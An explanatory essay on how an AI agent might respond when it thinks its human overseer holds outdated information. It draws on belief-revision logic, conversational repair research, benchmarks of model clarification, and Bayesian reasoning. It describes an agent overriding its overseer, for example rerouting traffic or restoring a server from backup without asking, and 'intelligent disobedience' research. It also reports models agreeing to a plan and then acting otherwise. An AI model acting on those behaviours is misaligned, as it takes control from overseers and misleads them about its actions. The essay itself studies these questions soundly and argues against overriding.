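# When an AI Believes Its Human Overseer Is Working from Outdated Information

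## What is at issue when an AI thinks its overseer's information is out of date?

Most instructions that people give an AI system rest on unstated assumptions, which linguists call presuppositions. "Book the usual room for Thursday" assumes that the usual room can still be booked. If the facts have changed since the person last checked, following the instruction may not achieve what they wanted. An AI that believes it has newer information can obey, point out the problem, wait, or act on its own view. The choice is hard because the AI may be the one with outdated information.

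The overseer is the person entitled to instruct, correct or stop the AI in a given task. For a chatbot this is usually the user; for software that runs a company's machines it may be an engineer or a supervisor.

Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and read files) looks after the servers that run a company's website. A monitoring report from 09:00 lists server B as healthy. At 14:00 the engineer on duty cites that report and tells the agent to move the site's traffic to B. But the agent has read in an 11:30 log entry that a technician replaced B's disk with an empty one, so the engineer seems to be working from outdated information. However, a colleague may have restored B's data at 13:30 without logging it, in which case B is fine and the agent's information is out of date. The agent can't tell from what it has read so far whether the data was restored.

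### Where an AI's beliefs come from

"Belief" here means anything a model's answers and actions assume to be true, whether or not the model has an inner life. Most of a model's beliefs come from training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict text from a very large collection; in post-training, the developer trains it further to act as an assistant. The AI company Anthropic (2026) describes this process for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says the training data included public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

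The training data has to end somewhere, and the date after which it contains little or nothing is the model's knowledge cutoff. Developers rarely move the cutoff of a finished model. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of where models' knowledge ends, gives two reasons: further training is often impractical for large models, and it risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new data damages what the model had already learned. Meanwhile, people keep using the model. Anthropic's page on *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the cutoff, 1 September 2026 as the release date, and 1 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date. By the time the model is retired, its cutoff will be at least fourteen months in the past.

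A single date also describes a model's cutoff only roughly. *LLMLagBench* found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. Some models state a cutoff earlier than their real one, yet make up events from long after their training ended, so asking a model how old its knowledge is may not help much. Models also don't always use the newer facts they have. In *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map, most models defaulted to old place names even when they knew the new ones.

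The other source of beliefs is the context, the text a model can see while it works, which includes messages, tool results and notes. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each current Claude model, and all of them can use tools. With these, an agent can search the web or read a log, and so learn about events long after its cutoff. But a tool result doesn't update after it arrives, so a log entry from 11:30 can still look current at 14:00, even if the situation has changed.

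The overseer has other sources of information, such as memory, phone calls, dashboards and conversations with colleagues. The agent may read every log line within seconds and still miss the one conversation that matters. People who work together keep such gaps small by maintaining common ground, which is what they all take for granted and assume the others do too. An engineer and an agent who have not communicated since morning have had little chance to do that.

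### Outdated beliefs and other disagreements

An outdated belief, unlike one that was never true, was true or well supported when the believer formed it and has since become false. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' wrong answers by checking them against dated records of who held which post. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2, to which the paper assigns a cutoff of September 2022, named Wolf. He was governor at the cutoff, but Shapiro had since replaced him, so the answer is outdated. When asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the model named Bilić, who appears nowhere in the club's recorded history of coaches. That answer looks invented, although the records could be incomplete.

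In an intermediate case, the model named Tuchel as Paris Saint-Germain's coach in 2026, although he had left the club before the model's training cutoff. The time since the cutoff therefore cannot fully explain the error.

A reader cannot tell these errors apart by tone, because models give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. The difference leaves some trace inside the models, though an ordinary user has no tool for detecting it. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on internal activity to separate answers that named a former post-holder from answers that matched nobody on record. Across six models with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, it scored between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

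Some disagreements between an AI and its overseer don't come from outdated information. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that surprises its owner by putting a birthday cake out on the patio. The owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, may think the patio is warm because the previous days were, or may know that the cake doesn't fit and the patio is cool but still object to keeping food outdoors. Only the belief about the patio's temperature is outdated. A weather update would correct that belief but wouldn't resolve an objection to keeping food outdoors.

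Spillner and colleagues count values and customs, as well as facts, as part of each side's "knowledge". That definition suits their purpose of working out what a robot should explain to its owner, but it is poorly suited to the question of who should decide. A thermometer can settle how cold the patio is, but the cake's owner gets to decide where the cake goes. An AI misunderstands its job if it treats a person's preference as an outdated fact to correct.

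An AI can also easily mistake a decision based on information it lacks for one based on old information. Say an assistant has seen a client's change-of-address notice, and its overseer tells it to post the invoice to the old address. The overseer may have missed the notice, or may know that the client's accountant still works there. Likewise, the engineer may have based the decision on the 13:30 restoration, which had happened half an hour earlier, and cited the five-hour-old report from 09:00 only because it was the document to hand.

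### Did the world change, or was the belief wrong all along?

Logicians have described part of this problem more precisely. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) separates two operations that earlier theory had treated as one. *Revision* takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, while *update* brings beliefs up to date when the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon, who first published the distinction in 1991, argued that no single set of rules could govern both.

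*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) retells their example. An observer looks into a badly lit room. Either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and it is too dark to tell which. The observer instructs a robot to make sure the book is on the floor. If the book is on the table, the robot moves it; otherwise it does nothing. What should the observer believe afterwards?

Let *b* mean "the book is on the table" and *m* mean "the magazine is on the table". The starting belief allows two possibilities, (*b* and not-*m*) or (not-*b* and *m*). The new information is not-*b*. Revision treats this as evidence about the original scene and rules out the possibility that contains *b*, which leaves not-*b* and *m*, so the magazine must be on the table. This is absurd, because it implies that putting a book on the floor can move a magazine onto the table. Update instead works out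 how the robot's action would have changed each possibility. If the book was on the table, the table is now bare, and if the magazine was there, it still is. The observer can therefore conclude only not-*b*.

Friedman and Halpern later pointed out, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* (1999), that the important distinction is whether the truth of sentences is fixed, rather than whether the world is. "The block is on the table" can stop being true, but adding a time, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table", fixes its truth. They show that when every sentence is dated, update comes very close to being a kind of revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* presents dated sentences as a useful approach to updating and traces the idea to Katsuno and Mendelzon themselves.

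Dates also fix a weakness in belief update. In *Belief Update Revisited* (2007), Lang gives an example in which exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and Bob then walks out. The office must now be empty, but Katsuno and Mendelzon's update cannot reach that conclusion. It updates each starting possibility separately and never rules any out, so it leaves open that Alice was there all along. Dated revision gets the right answer because it treats seeing Bob leave as evidence about who was in the office a moment earlier.

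The claims in the server story no longer appear to contradict each other once they are given times. "B was healthy at 09:00" and "B's disk was empty at 11:30" can both be true. The engineer and the agent disagree about B's state at 14:00, but neither has cited an observation from then. Each assumes that nothing has changed since an earlier observation. The agent knows that this assumption has already failed once today for the engineer, which is some reason to wonder whether it has failed for the agent too.

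Suppose instead that the 09:00 report was wrong from the start, because the monitoring program had checked a different machine. Then the agent should revise its belief and also doubt the rest of the report, including the entries for the other servers. If B changed after 09:00, the report is out of date, but the agent has no new reason to think it was unreliable. Often the evidence will not show which of these happened. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* illustrates this with Tweety, the stock bird of logic examples. Evidence that Tweety has a broken wing is equally consistent with a recent injury and with a wing that was broken all along, which the observer got wrong. The agent has better evidence than that observer because the log records an event, the replacement of a disk. A reading of "no data on B" alone would have fit both explanations.

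### Who is out of date

The description "the overseer has outdated information" fits only one of four situations. The server example could fit any of the four, depending on what else happened before 14:00.

| Case | What happened before 14:00 | Where that leaves them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human is outdated | Nobody restored B. | The engineer thinks B is ready; the agent is right that it is empty. |
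| Only the AI is outdated | The colleague restored B at 13:30. | The engineer is right that B is healthy; the agent still takes it to be empty. |
| Both are outdated | The colleague restored B at 13:30, and B's network link failed at 13:50. | B is neither healthy nor empty. It has its data, and no visitor can reach it. |
| Each is current about different things | Nobody restored B, but the engineer has just heard that server A, which carries the traffic now, will lose power at 14:15. | The agent is right about B and the engineer is right about A. |

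When only the AI's belief is outdated, the engineer may be right by luck. Events have returned B to the state the 09:00 report described, but the report is no better as evidence than it was before the disk change. Old sources and false beliefs often occur together, but showing that the engineer's source is old does not show that the engineer is wrong.

When the agent and the engineer each have current information about different things, it makes no sense to ask which of them is better informed overall. Acting alone, the agent would leave the traffic on a server that is about to go offline, and the engineer would send it to an empty one. They need to pool what they know, because whichever of them is right about B still lacks information the other has.

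Only someone who knows the whole story can apply these labels. At 14:00 the agent sees the same instruction and the same log entry in all four cases, so it needs a response it could defend without knowing which case it is in.

### Four responses

To *defer* is to carry out the overseer's instruction, or accept the overseer's account, despite disagreeing. The agent moves the traffic to B.

To *flag* is to tell the overseer about the discrepancy and leave the decision to them. The agent writes that a log entry from 11:30 shows an empty disk in B, asks whether anyone has restored it since, and then does what the engineer decides.

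*Holding* means reversibly pausing the disputed step until someone has checked the facts or the overseer answers. For example, the agent leaves the traffic where it is and checks B's disk.

An AI *overrides* its overseer when it acts on its own belief against the instruction or without the overseer's agreement. For example, the agent sends the traffic to server C instead.

An agent can easily flag a concern while deferring or holding. Holding silently is worse than it may appear, because the engineer will assume that the move has gone through. Overriding can also look like helpfulness. An agent that starts restoring B from last night's backup without asking has overridden the engineer. If the colleague had already restored B from a newer copy, the agent may have just wiped out that work.

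People sometimes want to be overridden. Trainers teach guide dogs to put the handler's safety above the handler's commands. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses the dogs to grade how far a machine might go. A dog that refuses to cross a dangerous road shows "occasional autonomy", and one that briefly takes control to pull its handler away from an obstacle shows a higher level. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this arrangement as a formal game between a human who gives instructions and a follower who knows more about the hazards. The follower prevents harm even when no safe path to the goal exists.

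The comparison with a guide dog makes the server agent's position look stronger than it is. A guide dog perceives the car in the present, which its handler cannot do, whereas the agent's advantage over the engineer is a log entry that is two and a half hours old. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* acknowledges that in real settings safe and harmful actions change over time, and that AI systems make mistakes. Both points count against a follower whose own information may be out of date.

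The dog at the kerb also shows that holding can become overriding when time is short. If the dog waits for the car to pass and then crosses, it has held. If the handler had only ten seconds to catch a bus, the same wait has overridden the handler. Similarly, an agent that leaves the traffic on server A while it checks B's disk is holding, as long as A stays up. If A loses power at 14:15 and the check takes until 14:20, the agent has overridden the engineer by waiting.

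## How do people keep and repair common ground, and how well do AI models do it?

The engineer's instruction to move the site's traffic to server B presupposes that B has the site's data. Philosophers and psychologists have explained how people can come to share an assumption like this without anyone checking it, and researchers who study recorded conversation have described how people catch the mistake when the assumption is wrong.

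### How an unspoken assumption becomes shared

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the best-known definition of common ground. A proposition *p* is common ground in a group if everyone accepts *p* for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts *p*, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing, since people often go along with a claim they privately doubt. On this account, a speaker who presupposes *p* treats it as already common ground, while a speaker who asserts *p* proposes adding it. If nobody objects, the group carries on the conversation as though *p* were true.

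In the server story, the engineer accepts that B is healthy and probably believes that the agent does too. The agent doesn't, so B's health is not common ground, although it looks like common ground to the engineer. If the engineer hasn't seen the 11:30 log entry, only the agent can notice the mismatch.

Another philosopher, David Lewis, described in 1979 what usually happens next. Suppose a woman tells her new colleagues that she has to collect her sister from the airport. They didn't know she had a sister, but instead of interrupting to say so, they just start taking it for granted that she has one. In what Lewis called accommodation, a presupposition that a remark needs comes into place when the remark is made, within limits and as long as nobody challenges it.

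Accommodation saves a lot of time and rarely does harm when the speaker is an authority on the matter, as people are about their own sisters. The engineer is not an authority on the disk's current state, but an unchallenged assumption about it is accepted in the same way. If the agent answers "On it", the engineer can reasonably treat B's health as agreed and act on it, perhaps by telling the agent to switch off server A. So an agent that defers silently carries out a doubtful instruction and also lets a possibly outdated belief into what the engineer takes to be common ground, where later instructions will depend on it.

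### Presenting, accepting and "sufficient for current purposes"

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people ordinarily want positive evidence that the other person has understood. They call the joint work of getting this evidence grounding. They were replying to accounts like Stalnaker's, in which a speaker who hears no objection can assume they were understood. Clark and Brennan objected that someone who waited only for signs of trouble would often assume this with little justification.

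They build on a model that Clark published with Edward Schaefer in 1989, which divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something, assuming that evidence of a certain strength will be enough to show that the listener has understood. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives that evidence and expects the speaker to recognise it. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara hasn't properly caught the end, so she says "have a car?", and Alan says "yeah" before she answers "no". In this model, Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she knew what he meant.

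In the model, a listener can be in one of four states. When Alan speaks to Barbara, she may not notice that he spoke, she may notice without hearing the words, she may hear the words correctly without knowing what he meant, or she may understand him. People show which state they have reached by nodding or saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by responding suitably, such as by answering a question.

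How much evidence of understanding people need depends on the purpose of the conversation. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that the parties mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A nod is enough for gossip, but a caller reading out a book's identification number wants to hear it repeated back.

All of this concerns understanding, and the agent already understands the engineer. It knows which server B is and what moving the traffic involves. Replying "Moving traffic to B now" would be good evidence that it understood the instruction, but wouldn't address the disagreement about B's disk. The grounding criterion still helps if "current purposes" covers the job as well as the words. To move live traffic, both parties need to know what the engineer wants and agree on whether B can handle it.

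### Why people say so little, and what the medium changes

An engineer could avoid the problem by saying, "Move the traffic to B, which was healthy at 09:00 according to the monitoring report, and I haven't checked since," but hardly anyone talks like this. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, explained why with what became known as the principle of least collaborative effort. The principle is that people try to minimise the work they do together, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Saying something short and letting the listener ask often takes less effort than composing a flawless message. Sometimes the speaker can't compose one anyway, because they don't know what the listener lacks.

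A speaker can therefore give a terse instruction without being careless, because they rely on the listener to speak up when something is missing or odd. If the listener never does, terse instructions are risky rather than efficient.

The medium affects how much effort this division of labour takes. Clark and Brennan compared media by asking, among other things, whether people can see and hear each other, whether messages arrive immediately, and whether people can reread and revise them. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews this work and later experiments. In one experiment on bicycle repair, pairs in the same place finished about 25% faster than pairs working at a distance. Seeing the work usually helps more than seeing the other person's face, because the helper can spot mistakes as they happen.

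Most people deal with AI models through text. Text is easy to reread, which helps when one side has a lot to explain. But the engineer can't see the agent reading the 11:30 log entry, and the agent can't hear any hesitation in the engineer's voice. Asking a question also holds up the work for longer when the answer may take twenty minutes. Brennan observes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people tend to say more before checking that they've been understood in email and letters than they do in speech. Similarly, an agent that works for an hour between messages can do a lot of work based on an outdated assumption before anyone looks.

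Text also makes it easier to leave a problem unresolved. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that Reddit users often start to clear up misunderstandings but often don't finish.

### Repair

In 1977, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described how people deal with trouble in conversation, which they called repair. Every repair has a trouble source, an initiation that signals the problem, and a completion that resolves it. Either the speaker or the listener can initiate the repair, and either can complete it, which gives four combinations. When Barbara asks "have a car?", she initiates a repair as the listener, and Alan completes it.

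*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) points out that people can treat anything as a trouble source and repair it, even if it was correct. So the agent can bring up B's disk without first establishing that the engineer is wrong.

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks found that speakers strongly prefer to fix their own utterances rather than have someone else do it, and to notice the problem themselves rather than have someone point it out. Clark and Brennan explain both preferences by effort, since a listener's correction takes extra turns and the speaker still has to accept it.

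Flagging fits this pattern, since the agent initiates the repair and the engineer completes it. An agent that sends the traffic to server C without asking does both, and gives the engineer no chance to reject the correction. People's preference in conversation can't settle who should decide about a server, but it suits this case. The engineer may know about the 13:30 restoration, and the agent's correction would then replace a true belief with an outdated one.

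### Three ways to ask

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tests whether listeners in different cultures initiate repair in different ways. It draws on 48.5 hours of informal conversation among families and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including English, Mandarin, Lao, Siwu in Ghana, and Argentine Sign Language. Listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. All twelve languages share the same three basic formats for doing this, which made up 92% of cases on average.

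| Format | Everyday example | What the agent could ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sorry, what do you mean?" | The same instruction again |
| Specific request | "Who?" | "Which check of B are you going by?" | "The 09:00 report" |
| Offered candidate | "She had a boy?" | "Has someone restored B since its disk was replaced at 11:30?" | "Yes", "No" or "What replacement?" |

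The open request is almost useless here, because speakers usually respond to one by repeating themselves, and the agent heard the instruction the first time. The specific request gets the engineer to reveal how old their source is, but the engineer still doesn't know why the agent is asking. The offered candidate shows the engineer the log entry and names the event that would make the agent's own information out of date. If the engineer replied "What replacement?", the agent would learn that the engineer had missed the replacement.

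Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners also choose the most specific format they can manage. In ordinary conditions, the estimated chance of an open request such as "huh?" was 39%. It rose to 78% when noise had interfered with the speaker's words and to 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. If one attempt failed, listeners tended to be more specific on the next. Listeners take on more of the total work when they use a more specific format, which Dingemanse and colleagues call altruistic because it would be easier to say "huh?" and leave the rest to the other person.

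Repair also takes little effort. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the utterance they fixed. The objection that an agent will pester people by asking questions is therefore weaker for short, specific questions than for vague ones. But these were relaxed conversations with immediate answers, and a question that halts a server migration is more disruptive than its length suggests.

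Offering a candidate also has a weakness, because a busy engineer may answer "yes" without checking. The agent would then have an answer that sounds like fresh evidence but may only repeat the 09:00 report.

### How often AI models ask

Researchers have run several tests of how well AI models keep and repair common ground. The newest model in the studies described here is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

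*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on preference data, which records the answers people like best, reduced the number of grounding acts that models produced. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real use through 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Bing Chat. It compared them with 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled what each turn did for mutual understanding, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones, with an average score of 0.75 where 1 is perfect.

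| What they measured | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify something | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify something | 6% | 3% |
| User's follow-up questions for each one from the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that answer more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that correct a misunderstanding or reword a request | 23% | 7% |

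Shaikh and colleagues say that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but that compares AI assistants with their users, who have a different role. The human assistants clarified just as rarely as the AI ones. The larger differences were that AI assistants asked far fewer follow-up questions than their users did, often gave long answers instead of asking a question, and left users with more to correct. Even these comparisons are rough, because the people in MultiWOZ were making enquiries and bookings, while chatbot users asked for almost anything. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make direct comparison difficult.

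Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble. The chance that a user's first message was an attempt to fix a problem was 12% in WildChat and 8% in Bing Chat. After one such message, the chance that the next would be another rose to 30% and 32%, respectively. This suggests that the first correction is a useful warning, and that an assistant that carries on as before is likely to need correcting again. It doesn't prove that the first failure caused the second, since a difficult request could produce both.

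The same team then built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small model to forecast from the request alone whether the user would later have to correct something, ask for clarification or follow up, and kept the requests for which the forecast was confident and right. One was a request for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, and another read only "I need to remove a heart". A model scores a point for asking a clarifying question when the user was likely to have to correct something or ask for clarification, for offering a follow-up when the user was likely to want one, or for doing neither when the request was clear.

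The seven models tested, from the GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, averaged 23%, below the 33% that guessing would score. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 27%. The models answered nearly everything, so they got 96% of the clear requests right but took the initiative on only 2% of the others.

The researchers used the forecasting model to decide when to prompt Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models. When the forecasting model predicted trouble, they told Llama to ask for clarification, and when it predicted a follow-up, they told Llama to offer one. Llama's score rose to 54%, twice that of the best unaided model. So the models were able to ask, but mostly didn't without a prompt. The gain partly reflects how the test was built, because the forecasting model was closely related to the one that had sorted the test's requests into categories, though trained on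 different data. On ordinary requests, it did only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.61 where guessing would score 0.5.

Outdated instructions pose a harder problem than most of the requests in Rifts because they can look complete. "I need to remove a heart" obviously leaves something out, but a model that asks only when a request is vague would carry out "Move the traffic to B." The agent has an advantage over the models in the benchmark because it has read a log entry that contradicts the instruction, but connecting the two and working out what the engineer hasn't seen takes a separate skill.

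### When neither side can see what the other is doing

Poelitz and colleagues built their February 2026 benchmark to test joint work on a task. A "helper" sees a pattern of four tiles and tells a "worker" how to recreate it from 24 similar-looking pieces, which only the worker can see. Each of the 40 participants did a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1, which played the worker for half of them and the helper for the other half. The helper received a snapshot of the worker's progress in half of the pairings, while in the rest the two had only their messages.

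Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work, as earlier studies of human pairs would predict. People who can't see each other's work normally make up for it by talking more and asking more questions. Surprisingly, the pairs without a shared view used about as many words as the others and made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs. They mostly told each other that things were fine, and they didn't get better from one puzzle to the next.

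Two kinds of failure in the chat logs may explain this. When one participant placed a piece and asked, "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the participant's progress and moved on to the next piece. In other cases, it failed to update its assumptions after a repair. One participant had it place a cream piece with horizontal lines, then told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, it placed the same piece in the original orientation, and the participant had to repeat the correction.

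This evidence is limited because Poelitz and colleagues give examples of failed updates but don't count them. The rotation example may not show a failed update, since each puzzle had a new pattern and the piece might have needed a different orientation. The study also had no human pairs, so the comparison with people depends on older experiments. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) partly fills that gap by comparing human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs on a picture-matching task over 356 dialogues. In those dialogues, models that handle both images and text couldn't establish shared descriptions in a way that kept communication smooth.

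In a September follow-up that also looked at the human side, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) gave the worker's role to newer models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They separately asked each model how likely each piece was to be the one the helper meant. The models' stated uncertainty rose when instructions were vaguer, but they seldom mentioned it in conversation. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 in between. When the set contained other pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while stated uncertainty hardly changed, which suggests that the models often didn't notice the alternatives and so couldn't ask about them.

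The researchers then showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether the worker had picked the right piece. When people saw only the model's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could tell right choices from wrong ones no better than chance. Those messages often repeated the helper's own description, which counts as positive evidence of understanding in Clark and Brennan's sense but didn't help people judge the choices here. "Moving traffic to B now" has the same defect.

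Acceptance of wrong choices fell to 36% when the message described the piece precisely and added a note of doubt, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had added the doubts to choices they knew were wrong. When the doubts instead followed the model's own stated uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions. For an agent that thinks its overseer is out of date, this favours naming the particular fact over expressing general unease. "The 11:30 log shows an empty disk in B" gives the engineer something to check, even if the agent is a poor judge of how worried to be.

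### What models do when someone challenges them

A person can also start a repair when they think the AI is wrong. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with 5,111 short maths problems, about half of which had no answer because information was missing or made no sense. After each reply, they challenged the model in one of three ways, which closely match the three formats in the table above. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether it was sure that its particular answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", although 36 was never the right answer.

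The five models behaved very differently. GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, whatever the challenge, but it also kept 72% to 77% of its wrong answers. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave up 31% to 43% of its correct answers to solvable problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept its correct answers to solvable problems. When it had wrongly answered an unsolvable problem, it often recognised the mistake if the challenge contained no number. If the challenge offered the number 36, it corrected itself only 13% of the time, and 39% of its replies were new wrong answers.

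The offered candidate is the format that serves people best, because it carries the most information, but that becomes a drawback if the information is wrong and the model accepts it. An engineer who says "B's fine, isn't it?" is also offering a candidate, and a model that yields easily would drop its correct belief about the disk. A model that resists correction as much as GPT-4o would have the opposite fault, and might keep relying on the 11:30 log entry after the engineer had explained about the restoration. Maths problems are a limited guide to either case, because nobody has newer information about a sum and a bare "Are you sure?" is not evidence that the model's answer is wrong. An engineer's account of what happened at 13:30 is evidence that the model should use to update its belief.

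Sharing the same facts doesn't guarantee coordinated action. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of AI models negotiate over a common pool of resources in 720 four-round games, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. If the two together asked for more than the pool held, neither got anything. The models reacted well to this kind of failure, repeating the same allocation only 0.6% of the time. They repeated it 29% of the time when the result was worse than it could have been but nothing had visibly gone wrong. The study had no human pairs for comparison, and people also settle for results that are good enough. Still, an outdated assumption often causes the less visible kind of failure, at least at first. For example, a server with an empty disk can accept traffic for some time before anyone notices the problem.

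Yao and colleagues also removed the information gap by showing GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's goals in full before they began. An AI model that labelled the transcripts found the pair working from mismatched pictures of the situation in 37.5% of rounds without this information and 1% with it. Yet the share of rounds in which a model agreed to a plan and then did something else barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. An engineer who tells the agent that B has been restored, and hears it agree, therefore still has reason to check where the traffic went.

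## How can an AI tell that a person's information is out of date?

To conclude that the engineer's information is out of date, the agent needs evidence that the engineer believes server B still has the site's data, and evidence that B has lost it. The 11:30 log entry is evidence only that B has lost the data. The agent has to judge what the engineer believes from what the engineer says, reads and asks for.

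### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | In the server story | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the person states or presupposes | "B is healthy", or just "Move the traffic to B" | Strong if they state it, weaker if they only presuppose it. Neither shows when they last checked. |
| The date of the source they cite | The 09:00 report | Strong evidence of what they consulted. They may know something newer and not mention it. |
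| A record of what they have opened or received | The log viewer's list of who opened the log after 11:30 | Fairly strong if they opened the log, weak if someone only sent it to them. |
| An instruction that makes sense only if the old fact held | An order to move live traffic to a server with an empty disk | Weak alone, because other facts could also make sense of it. |

A record that an engineer opened a log or was sent a message doesn't prove that they saw the news in it. They may not have scrolled to the 11:30 entry or read the message. A missing record is usually even weaker evidence that they don't know, since the technician may have mentioned the new disk over the phone. It is stronger evidence if the agent knows that such news appears only in the log.

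An odd instruction sometimes reveals a mistaken belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program stops with an error about a missing package, and who asks an agent to reinstall the package. It is already on the computer, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. Reinstalling makes sense only if the package is missing, so the user probably thinks it is.

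The order to move traffic to B is harder to interpret. An engineer who hadn't seen the log would give it because B looked healthy, and an engineer who knew that a 13:30 restoration had made B healthy again would give the same order. Evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. Both explanations lead to the same order here, so the AI can't tell from the order alone whether the engineer's information is out of date.

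Ruan and colleagues asked people with software expertise to examine 100 real coding sessions between users and AI agents. In 47 sessions, the opening instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The annotators linked 25 of these to the user's limited view of the project, 17 to preferences, past experience or similar factors, and 5 to neither. Missing information therefore explained only about half of the flawed instructions, and missing information isn't always outdated information. The sample included only sessions of more than eight turns, which may have made flawed instructions look more common than they are.

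The agents handled these cases poorly. In 22 of the 47 sessions they followed the flawed instruction literally, and in 16 they asked about an ambiguity but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem. They recognised the gap in the user's understanding and acted to close it in only 9 sessions (19%).

An agent also can't check some mistaken assumptions by looking them up. *XYBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to misconceptions, points out that many misconceptions concern how to do a task rather than what is true. If the engineer wrongly thinks that moving traffic will fix a slow website, no log entry will show that the instruction is mistaken.

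### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a standard way to combine uncertain clues. The agent lists the possible explanations and gives each a prior, its probability before the new evidence. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives updated probabilities that add up to 1.

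Suppose the agent has received the instruction and now considers that the engineer cited the 09:00 report. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of citing the report | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer hasn't seen the 11:30 entry | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| The engineer knows something newer about B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
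| The engineer has another reason | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.45, and 0.40 divided by 0.45 is about 0.89. The citation is much stronger evidence than the instruction because someone who knew about a restoration would probably have mentioned it instead of a five-hour-old report.

The result also depends on the priors. If the agent knows that technicians nearly always phone the engineer on duty after working on a disk, it might start with 0.1 for "hasn't seen the entry", 0.7 for "knows something newer" and 0.2 for "another reason". After the same citation, the probabilities are now 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12, so the first two explanations are almost equally likely.

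Likelihoods can be wrong too. If engineers often cite whichever report is handy, even when they know more, the second likelihood might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. With the original priors, the probability that the engineer hasn't seen the entry would then be 0.74.

The agent can then use the access record, which lists everyone who opened the log after 11:30. Suppose an engineer who hadn't seen the entry would have only a 5% chance of being on the list, perhaps because they opened the log and missed the line. Under either of the other explanations, the chance is 40%. If the engineer is on the list, the probability that they hadn't seen the entry falls from 0.89 to 0.5. If not, it rises only to 0.93. The agent should therefore check the list even when it already feels fairly sure, because finding the engineer there would leave it unsure.

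Multiplying clues like this works only if each adds new information. If the engineer says "B is healthy" while reading from the 09:00 report, the remark and the report are one clue, and counting both would make the agent overconfident.

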